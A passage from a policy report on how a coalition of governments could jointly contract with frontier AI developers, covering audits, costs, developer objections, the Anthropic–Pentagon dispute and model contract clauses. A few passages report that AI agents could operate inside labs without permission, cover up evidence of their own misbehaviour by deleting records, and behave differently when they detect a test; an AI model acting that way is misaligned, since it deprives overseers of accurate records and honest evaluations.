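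Outsiders can check much less of the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

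METR did, however, secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A coalition should insist on at least the same right for its auditors. As with the full report on weight security, a few named officials should be able to read the evidence at the developer's offices. The developer should not be able to remove the auditor's verdict on any term.

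Redactions may be less of a problem for most terms in the pooled contract. A rival could learn very little from how many people can copy Anthropic's weights or how quickly it sent an incident notice, though it could learn a lot from how Anthropic speeds up its research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. It states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

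### Levels of assurance and the supply of auditors

An audit that relies on the company's documents deserves less trust than one that tests them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
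| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this description, METR's autumn work comes close to AAL-2 on one subject, because it drew on confidential data and interviews from inside the company. A coalition could reasonably ask for AAL-1 in the first year and AAL-2 when the contract is renewed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with stronger ones for fields such as health and defence.

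There is no exact count of qualified auditors because frontier AI auditing has no accreditation programme. Brundage and colleagues propose creating one, along with a body to supervise the auditors. Anthropic already gives three evaluators access (METR, SecureBio and Accenture), and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Counting Redwood Research and a few security firms, probably fewer than ten organisations have publicly done such work inside a frontier developer.

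Specialist evaluators also have few people to send. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace and company equipment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in response that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Many accounting and security firms can check an access list or a deletion log, but far fewer can tell whether a safety test measured the right thing. The coalition should therefore hire an ordinary security firm to check data handling and weight protection, and reserve the specialists for testing and incidents involving AI agents.

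### Twelve audits or one

Suppose twelve governments each send an auditor to the same developer. The audit length and number of interviews below are based on METR's work at Anthropic, and the other figures are invented.

| Developer's work for one audit | Staff days |
|---|---|
| Setting up accounts, equipment and escorts | 10 |
| Finding documents and answering written questions | 40 |
| Fifteen interviews, each taking half a day for two employees | 15 |
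| One full-time contact person for eleven weeks | 55 |
| Checking the draft for errors and trade secrets | 20 |
| **Total** | **140** |

Twelve separate audits would take 1,680 staff days a year, the work of nearly eight full-time employees. A shared audit would take 140 days, plus time for follow-up questions from each government. If those questions took five days per government, the total would be 200 days, or about one employee's work for the year.

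The developer could reuse some of its answers, but even if each audit after the first took half as much work, twelve separate audits would need 910 days, more than four times as many as the shared audit.

At $2,000 a day, another invented figure, separate audits would cost a large developer $3.4 million and a shared audit $400,000. Both are small compared with the lower estimate of $150 million in annual profit on the $1 billion contract. But separate audits would involve 180 interviews instead of 15, many of them with the same few heads of security and safety. Those people are hard to replace, and the interviews would take time they need for preventing incidents.

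The shortage of auditors is an even stronger reason to share audits. Twelve teams the size of METR's, working at the same time, would need 30 full-time specialists. One team doing the audits in turn would need 132 weeks, so the last government would wait two and a half years for its results. The same team could complete a shared audit of three developers in 33 weeks.

With a shared audit, one auditor's mistake could mislead all twelve governments. The coalition could change the auditor every three years and let any two members ask for a second opinion on a finding.

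### Objections to outside auditors

Developers will worry first about trade secrets, with some reason, since an auditor may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire. They propose a waiting period before people can move between auditing and the industry. METR's own rules sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

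Protecting a developer's secrets is harder when a coalition member has its own AI industry. An American developer might reasonably ask whether French officials would pass its methods to Mistral. Government officials should therefore see the auditor's findings on each term but not the working notes, except for the few officials named to read disputed evidence.

Auditors can also be targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through part of a system that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called the incidents near misses and spent more on security.

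Keeping the evidence in the developer's building, on the developer's computers, removes much of this danger. But it also lets the company watch the auditors, because whoever manages a laptop can usually see which files its user opens. Employees should therefore have a way to contact auditors outside the company's systems if they want to report a hidden incident.

A paid assessor may go easy on its client in any kind of audit. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But the coalition shouldn't assume that donors will always pay to check a government contract.

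The coalition could pay the auditor itself. An audit by a team like METR's would take about 27.5 person-weeks. At an invented price of $10,000 per person-week, it would cost $275,000, or about $23,000 for each of the twelve governments. Even at ten times that price, each government would pay less than 0.3% of the average share of the $1 billion contract.

The most serious objection to audit rights is that auditors can end up checking only paperwork. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). An auditor who only confirmed that the filter existed would have missed it too, but one who sent the filter a few forbidden requests every week might have found the gap in the first month.

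Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, and they want each conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change. A new release or a serious incident would then lead to a review in addition to the annual visit, and automated checks would run in between, much like the tests GSA may run on models in service. Anthropic may be moving in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. A coalition could ask these evaluators to check its terms as well, which would be cheaper than sending its own team, but Anthropic would have chosen the evaluators.

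### Promises that no audit can confirm

Even with every right in the table, an auditor could not prove that a developer never trained on government data. Auditors can search the training files they know about and block the routes into them, but they cannot search a copy that nobody recorded. No reliable method exists for listing the documents a finished model was trained on by examining its weights. An auditor also could not prove that a developer had kept a promise to delete every copy, because some copies may be unrecorded.

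An auditor cannot certify that nobody has stolen the weights, because a skilled intruder may have erased the traces. The coalition should instead ask for a promise the auditor can check. For example, the developer could promise to investigate every large unexplained transfer of data within 24 hours and keep the results. If an auditor finds a transfer that nobody investigated, the developer has broken the contract, whether or not a theft occurred.

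Auditors would find it equally hard to confirm that a developer had reported every incident. They can compare the notices with the logs, but the logs may be incomplete. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent deleted the record of its actions, the developer might unknowingly fail to report an incident and the auditor might not detect the omission.

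An auditor can confirm that government testers received the right model for the agreed period, but not that they found everything it can do. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, and a new technique may reveal an ability months later. The contract should therefore require the developer to give access and answer questions truthfully, but should not require anyone to certify that the model is safe.

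If the US government barred a developer from reporting a theft, its staff could not lawfully tell the auditor either. An American auditor who discovered the theft anyway might receive the same order, and a foreign auditor might not be allowed into the building.

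## How developers respond to terms they dislike

A developer that dislikes a term, such as an annual audit, can refuse to sell. Less drastically, it can negotiate the term down, build a separate product for governments, sell through an intermediary that takes on the duty, or delay its products in the region that imposes the rule. Technology companies have done all of these. Refusals are rare, and in the best-known one, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions on AI, not more.

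### Negotiating the term down

The closest precedent for a demanding security term is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires US defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020, with five levels and an outside assessment for every contractor. In November 2021, after industry complained about the cost, the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let many companies assess themselves. It began putting the requirement into contracts only in November 2025. Tillipman writes that industry narrowed the programme and slowed it for years, but contractors "rarely walk away from the customer."

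Many defence contractors cannot walk away from the Pentagon because it is their main customer. A coalition that supplied about 1.5% of a developer's revenue would have much less leverage. The coalition should expect at least as much bargaining as the Pentagon faced, and a greater chance that the developer gives up the contract.

Frontier developers bargained in a similar way over the American order on early access to their models. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. Tillipman recounts that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly telephoned to object. Twelve days later the president signed the version with 30 days of access instead of 90. OpenAI agreed to take part within days, and Altman said the order "gets the balance right." The companies had another reason to agree, because they expected to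 help write the remaining details.

In both cases, the requirement stayed in place but the numbers changed. A coalition should therefore decide before negotiations which numbers it can compromise on, such as the length of a test or the frequency of an audit.

### Suppliers and the GovAI Coalition

American local governments have tried something closer to a pooled contract through the GovAI Coalition, which San José and several other public bodies launched in October 2023. The coalition had more than 300 member agencies by the end of 2024. Members buy separately but can attach the same standard clauses to their contracts.

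According to *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024), the clauses require the supplier to complete an "AI FactSheet" and keep it accurate, explain how its system produces its outputs, and demonstrate that it manages bias. The FactSheet covers training and test data, performance, and the system's inputs and outputs. Before the coalition had this form, one company selling translation software refused to tell an agency how accurate the software was, saying the figure was proprietary.

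Nobody seems to have published how many suppliers accepted the agreement. Polsky and Doty give no count, and neither do Sharma and Adler (2024) in *The Power of the Collective Purse*. They do report that members had trouble getting companies to fill in the FactSheet when they asked alone, and had more success when they asked together. Suppliers also choose to attend the coalition's weekly meetings, where they may comment on drafts but not advertise. Sharma and Adler think companies like having one set of requirements instead of a different one in every city.

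This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Doty worked for San José, and without a count we can't tell how often suppliers refused. The clauses also mainly require documents, which cost far less than better protection for model weights. Sharma and Adler themselves warn that suppliers may resist standards they find too strict or expensive.

The GovAI Coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a shared registry, so a supplier does not have to answer the same questions for every member. A coalition of national governments could easily do the same with certificates and audit results, while restricting access to the sensitive ones.

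### A separate product for governments

Developers can also give governments a different product. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude Gov differs from the commercial service. Its usage policy allowed some work that Anthropic restricts for other customers, including offensive cyber operations. A monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything.

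A developer will evidently give up the ability to see a customer's prompts if it trusts the customer enough. But that trust took time to establish. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Pooling makes a separate product more affordable for the developer. Suppose the product costs $40 million a year to maintain (an invented figure). At the 15% margin used earlier, a single government spending $100 million would bring in $15 million of profit before that cost, so the developer would lose $25 million on the product. Ten such governments sharing one product would bring in $150 million, leaving $110 million after the maintenance cost.

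A developer can meet terms that cover only the contracted product by offering a separate government edition, but this doesn't meet terms that cover the whole company. For example, if a coalition asks for better protection of all frontier weights and the developer offers only a government edition, thieves can still steal the ordinary model from the research cluster.

### Selling through an intermediary

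Palantir supplies Claude to the US military as part of its Maven Smart System. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) explains that when a developer supplies the government through an intermediary, the developer's rights may depend on its agreement with the intermediary, which the government did not sign. The intermediary can handle secure hosting, access logs and certification, so the developer has to change very little.

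American law also gives main contractors a reason to control their suppliers. The False Claims Act penalises false statements made to obtain government money, so a contractor that certifies compliance can be liable if a supplier's failure makes the certificate untrue. Tillipman expects contractors to write duties such as incident reporting and cooperation with audits into their agreements with developers in response. A developer might therefore have to meet the government's terms without signing a government contract.

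A coalition could create a similar incentive by requiring the intermediary to certify compliance and pay damages if a certificate is false. But the intermediary cannot verify what happens on a developer's research cluster unless the developer gives it access. It might accept the duty anyway, raise its price to cover the risk and hope nothing goes wrong. The coalition could then claim money from the intermediary after a theft, but the model weights would be no safer.

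### Late and missing launches in the EU

Developers have often released AI products late in the EU. They usually blame regulation, and they have an interest in doing so because they also lobby against it. The table compares their explanations with other evidence.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Company's explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | It wanted to consult regulators first | The Irish data regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information |
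| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Without training on Europeans' posts, the product would be "second-rate" | The Irish regulator had asked for a pause in that training, but Meta eventually launched without it |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | European regulation was too unpredictable | The licence did not exclude the UK, which has similar data protection law |
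| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules could weaken users' security | Macs, which those rules did not cover, got it in the EU in October 2024 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason | None that settles the question |

The evidence that regulation caused the delay is strongest for Bard, because the regulator confirmed the problem. Apple's explanation fits the difference between phones and Macs, though Apple might have delayed the phone version to pressure the EU. Meta's explanation for its assistant was at best incomplete, since the company later decided that a version without European training data was good enough to release.

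The EU waited three months for Anthropic's most powerful model in 2026 mainly because the company was giving it only to selected organisations. European rules had little to do with the delay.

These cases are an imperfect guide to procurement. A company that cannot comply with a law has to keep its product out of the region because the law applies to every sale there, whereas a contract applies only to those who sign it. A developer that disliked a pooled contract could turn it down and keep selling to private customers in the same countries, such as banks, so it would have no reason to withhold a model from the whole region. It might instead give ministries new models later than it gives them to private customers.

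### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

*The Intercept* sued to obtain the paperwork for the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three other developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes plans for prototypes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

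The restrictions existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its usage restrictions.

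On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused to provide the access the Pentagon wanted. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company "cannot in good conscience" do so. He also stressed how much it already did for the military, including being the first frontier developer on the military's classified networks.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter was narrower than the announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

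OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. It accepted "any lawful use" but tied autonomous weapons and surveillance to existing laws and policies. After a public backlash, it added that the military would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Tillipman considers the word "intentionally" a possible loophole, because an agency could collect information about Americans as a by-product of another task.

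Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar limits. Tillipman sees the main difference in who would interpret them. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI's wording left the interpretation to the government. OpenAI relied more on technical control, by running the models in its own cloud and keeping its filters on. Nobody has published the full agreement, so it is unclear what happens if a filter blocks a lawful military request.

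### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin struck down one of the designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

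The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

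The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. The majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had written the law for hostile actors who use deception. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that ordinary, openly stated licence terms could now get a supplier excluded.

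On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

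### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

The dispute shows that a developer may forgo government business, but it does not show that safety terms drive developers away. The Pentagon's condition was that the developer remove its safeguards, while a coalition would ask for more of them. This difference matters because the dispute is sometimes cited as a warning to governments that put conditions on AI purchases.

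Anthropic's refusal shows how much a developer may lose by standing on a principle. Losing the contract would have cost the company little. The designation was a much greater danger, and Hegseth had threatened it before the company refused. The earlier acceptance rule, which is based only on money, would probably not have predicted the refusal. Anthropic did get some compensation, however. Tillipman notes that a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store.

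Even a developer that fights its own government in court may keep selling to other parts of it. Anthropic's break with the US government was never complete. The NSA uses Claude Mythos, and the president's June memorandum on military AI allows a waiver for it, according to Breaking Defense. By October, civilian agencies were buying from Anthropic on better terms than before.

OpenAI's quick deal also shows how little time a large buyer may need to replace a supplier. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the government wanted. A coalition that asks for stronger safeguards might also find a willing supplier, but it has a much smaller budget and cannot threaten to blacklist anyone.

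### How Memorandum 11 could conflict with allied terms

The president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June, three months after the designation. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

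The memorandum does not mention allied governments' contracts, so any conflict with them is inferred. A conflict would most likely arise if the coalition and the US military used the same model and a pooled contract required the developer to change or withdraw it.

| Possible coalition term | Conflict with the memorandum |
|---|---|
| No training on government data | None apparent |
| Notice of incidents | None apparent, unless the incident involves American secrets |
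| Early access for testers | No direct conflict, though other US policies may prevent it |
| Protection of weights | Little, since the memorandum also wants agencies to help developers secure their models |
| Fix or withdraw a model everywhere after a bad test | Likely, because the change would also affect American users |
| Coalition approval before any change to a tested model | Likely, because two governments could give opposite answers |

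Suppose British testers find that a model will help write malware, and the coalition's contract gives the developer ten days to retrain it for all customers. A US agency that relies on the model for cyber operations might refuse to approve the change. The developer would then have to break one of its two contracts, almost certainly the coalition's. If the clause required the fix only in the coalition's service, or let the coalition stop using the model, the developer could satisfy both contracts.

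The coalition should also apply limits on use only to its own members. If a pooled contract required a developer to forbid mass surveillance by all its customers, the developer would have to impose on the Pentagon the kind of restriction that got Anthropic designated.

A one-year exception would not help much with a three-year pooled contract, because the developer could not count on a renewal. The memorandum also directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI "governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. This directive is aimed mainly at adversaries, but an official who disliked the coalition's terms could try to classify them as such a threat.

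How strictly agencies will apply the memorandum is still somewhat uncertain. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* includes separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen finds that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. Horowitz asks how the United States would benefit from losing a leading developer's talent and technology. If agencies share his doubt, they may use exceptions generously.

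### Exits over safety requirements

As far as public reporting shows, no frontier developer has stopped selling to governments because a buyer demanded more safety or security. The closest case is Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government security certifications it did not have. It later obtained more certifications, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers for the replacement contract.

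A security requirement helped keep a large developer out of one competition, but not out of the market. The absence of other cases is only mildly reassuring, because few governments have yet asked frontier developers for anything as demanding as an SL4 weight standard or an annual audit of the whole company. A developer that dislikes a draft can also decline to bid without saying why.

### Terms that make exit likelier

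A developer is most likely to withdraw when a term conflicts with the law of its home country, because a higher price would not make the sale legal. A coalition can reduce this risk by excusing the developer from any term in the contract that a binding order prevents it from meeting, as suggested earlier for test access.

The next factor is whether a term affects a developer's business worldwide, though not every such term costs as much as a release delay. Developers have little reason to leave over a clause that holds them to their existing practice, but they are much more likely to leave if it changes what they can sell to other customers or when they can sell it.

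An open-ended delay is also risky, even if only the coalition has to wait. On the earlier figures, the contract would stay profitable for the developer if such a wait lasted up to about 79 days per release. If the clause lets testers continue "until satisfied", the developer's lawyers have to plan for a longer wait than that and may advise against signing.

When buyers demand secrets, developers usually negotiate over what to disclose before they consider walking away. The translation company withheld its accuracy figure, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence instead of refusing the assessment. A developer is more likely to walk away if it cannot control who reads the material, for example if ten governments receive full technical reports and one of them funds a competitor.

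## Writing the terms into one contract

If the coalition made all five terms compulsory from the first day, a developer that objected only to audits would have to turn down the whole contract. The coalition can keep such a bidder by making each part of a term either a condition of entry, a source of extra points or a duty that starts later.

### Sorting the terms

The coalition should keep its list of pass/fail conditions short, because it can't easily relax them once bidding has started. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets public buyers negotiate over bids, but not over their minimum requirements or award criteria. Any term the coalition might trade away should therefore be a scored criterion.

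| Term | Pass/fail from the start | Scored | Phased in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No training, and deletion within a fixed time | – | – |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours | – | – |
| Testing | No member uses a model until testers have had their full period | Days of access before public release | – |
| Weights | The developer's present controls, written into the contract | – | SL3 certificate after 12 months, dated plan for SL4 after 24 |
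| Audit | Existing certificates and answers to written questions | A yearly independent audit | The same audit becomes pass/fail in the next contract |

A bidder that refused the data limits would offer governments less than it already offers banks, so the coalition would lose little by excluding it. The coalition can also require developers to notify it of incidents, because they already have to write many of the same reports for regulators.

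Testing before use and access before public release need separate terms because the coalition fully controls only the first. Members can always decline to use an untested model, whatever the US government does. Early access depends partly on that government, and requiring it could have disqualified both Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. Awarding points for each day of early access rewards developers that can provide it without excluding those that can't.

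A developer can commit to its present controls on model weights immediately, but stronger ones may require new buildings, chips and staff checks. Suppliers tend to ask for time even for much lighter rules. PSC, for example, asked for GSA's AI clause to be phased in. Audits start as a scored criterion because developers are likely to resist them most, and the bids will show how much scrutiny each company would accept.

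### How extra credit becomes an entry requirement

Tillipman calls a pass/fail condition a "floor" and a scored criterion a "discriminator". She argues that a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because suppliers change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Once most bidders comply, the buyer can turn the discriminator into a floor and still have enough competition.

The White House budget office created FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, in 2011 with guidance on how agencies should authorise cloud services. A shared approval saved each agency from repeating the security analysis, so agencies came to depend on it and providers needed it to make sales. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. GSA's AI clause may be early on the same path from guidance to law. Will explains that the clause temporarily departs from the ordinary rules and remains policy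 until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

A purchasing rule can also change what private customers get. US law requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and Tillipman recounts that companies found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain a separate federal version. Protection of model weights could spread the same way, since a developer's customers use the same weights.

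Tillipman worries that the American framework for testing frontier models could become a requirement whose content is secret. The NSA's threshold for a "covered" model is classified. Developers have no right to see the assessment, and the executive order gives them no way to challenge it. A company could therefore lose government sales because of a standard that its lawyers, its competitors and independent experts have never read.

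She would have the government publish its testing method but not the questions, since developers would tailor their models to them. Threat details would go in a confidential annex. A coalition should do the same. It should also announce, before the first tender, when each scored item will become compulsory.

An excluded bidder needs some way to contest a secret test. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft allowed unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks, but the government had to reveal the benchmarks if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. Revealing the questions would spoil them for later tests, so a coalition could show them only to an arbitrator with a security clearance.

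### Model wording for the five terms

These drafts are a starting point for lawyers. The sums of money are placeholders, and the schedules would contain the technical details.

- **Data:** "The Developer shall use Government Data only to provide, bill for and secure the service, shall not train any model on it, and shall delete it within 30 days. It shall report a breach to the duty desk within 72 hours of discovering it, and a senior officer shall certify compliance to the Coalition every year. Members may withhold 10% of a quarter's fees after a breach, and may end the contract and recover a year's fees after a false certificate."
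- **Incidents:** "The Developer shall notify the duty desk within 72 hours after any of its safety or security staff reasonably suspects an event listed in Schedule 1, or within 24 hours if the event endangers life or a member's systems. A senior officer shall certify every quarter that the Developer has reported all such events. A late notice costs $50,000 a day, and deliberate concealment, if an arbitrator confirms it, costs a quarter of the annual price."
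- **Testing:** "The Developer shall give the lead institute every new frontier model, including a version with reduced safeguards, at least 20 business days before any member uses it, or two days before for a minor update under Schedule 2. The institute's access records shall settle disputes about dates. Members shall not use or pay for the model until this period ends, but the Developer may release it to other customers at any time."
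- **Weights:** "The Developer shall apply the controls in Schedule 3 to every copy of a frontier model's weights, including copies on research machines, and an assessor approved by the Coalition shall send it a certificate every year. The Developer shall fix a critical weakness within 30 days of the assessor's report and a moderate one within 90. If it misses a deadline, members may refuse its new models until it has fixed the weakness."
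- **Audit:** "Once a year, and within 20 working days of a request after a serious incident, the Developer shall let the Coalition's auditor examine the records, staff and systems needed to check each promise in this contract. The auditor shall send members a verdict on every promise, and the Developer may correct facts but not remove a verdict. While the Developer refuses access, members may withhold 10% of its fees."

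The data clause also needs a schedule for the end of the contract. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises buyers to agree on the format of the deletion record before they sign. GSA's final clause requires contractors to delete fine-tuned weights, search indexes and temporary copies, so a record that lists only uploaded files would be incomplete.

If a coalition buys through a reseller, it will get weaker proof of compliance than if it buys directly from the developer. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that American contractors can use signed statements from their suppliers and records of their own checks to demonstrate compliance. These documents show that the reseller asked the right questions, but not whether the developer answered them truthfully.

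### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Effect on the developer | Effect on members | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | A small, immediate loss | Almost none | Late notices and ordinary breaches |
| Suspension of a model | Lost usage charges until it fixes the problem | Officials use an older or rival model | Serious weaknesses, changes after testing |
| Loss of the right to bid | A lost chance at the next contract | Fewer bidders next time | Repeated breaches |
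| Termination | Loss of the remaining contract | They must move every connected system | Concealment and false certificates |

On a $1 billion contract, 10% of a quarter's fees is $25 million. That is a sixth of the developer's annual profit on the contract, by the lower estimate, so the people managing the account would care. But Anthropic takes in that much in a little over three hours, and it probably wouldn't change its research or release plans to keep the money.

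Suspension has the advantage that the developer's losses grow until it acts. If the suspended model accounted for the whole contract, the developer would lose about $2.7 million a day. Members should be able to suspend one model without suspending the others, or they will hesitate to suspend any.

A ban on bidding deters a developer most when its contract is close to renewal. But the coalition has only three or four credible sellers to choose from, so the ban should end when an auditor confirms that the company has fixed the problem.

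### Making a threat to leave believable

Termination is the most severe remedy in the contract, but the threat becomes less believable with each service that depends on the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a member has connected a model to 60 systems, and replacing it would take 18 months and cost $120 million. If the developer's breaches do the member $30 million of harm, the member will complain but keep using the model. If the member had prepared in advance and reduced the cost of switching to $20 million, it could afford to leave, and the developer would have more reason to fix the problem.

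Preparation starts with a list of every system that uses the model. After the June 2026 shutdown, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for indirect uses too, such as a sales tool that automatically sends requests to the model. Members also need their own test cases, so they can tell within days whether another model does the work well enough. They should keep some work with a second supplier and move one real service to it for a week each year, because an untested plan will probably fail in places. The contract should also guarantee 12 months of service at the old price after termination.

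Members need much of this preparation even if the developer never breaks a promise. Zava points out that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. A ministry that needs 18 months to replace a model wouldn't be ready in time either, although moving to the same company's next version should be easier. The coalition could reasonably ask for six months' notice.

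### When the home government forbids performance

An American developer can't honestly promise foreign governments uninterrupted service, because the US government could restrict its models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government attached conditions when it lifted its June restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The commerce secretary said his department could reimpose the restrictions.

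The contract should therefore say what happens during an order:

"If a written order from its home government forbids the Developer to perform a term, the order excuses the Developer from that term while it lasts. The Developer shall tell the Coalition within two working days unless the law forbids this, keep supplying every model that the order does not cover, and refund fees for the models it does cover. If the order lasts more than 60 days, any member may leave without charge."

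As with test access, an informal request would not excuse the developer, but it would lead only to a modest price reduction.

The duty to keep supplying other models could matter a lot. Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available in June, and those would have been good enough for most office work. But software set to use the newest model automatically might have stopped working. Members should be able to choose a fixed version and name a fallback in advance.

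Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. The coalition could also ask for a copy of any report that concerns a member's systems, where US law allows it.

### New versions and shared findings

The terms should apply to any model the developer supplies to a member, whatever its name. Otherwise the developer could promise to protect "Model 5" and replace it with "Model 5 Plus" a month later. The testing period should restart whenever the developer changes the weights, although a minor update would need only the short test.

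Under GSA's final clause, as Zava describes it, contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to offer a replacement alongside the old model for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one. If another company retires the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor.

A coalition should require an overlap between the old and new models, in addition to the testing period. Twenty business days of testing take 28 calendar days, and a further 30 days of overlap would let ministries try their own cases. The total of 58 days would just fit within the 61 days' notice that Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4.5, but only if the company handed over the new model almost as soon as it announced the old one's retirement.

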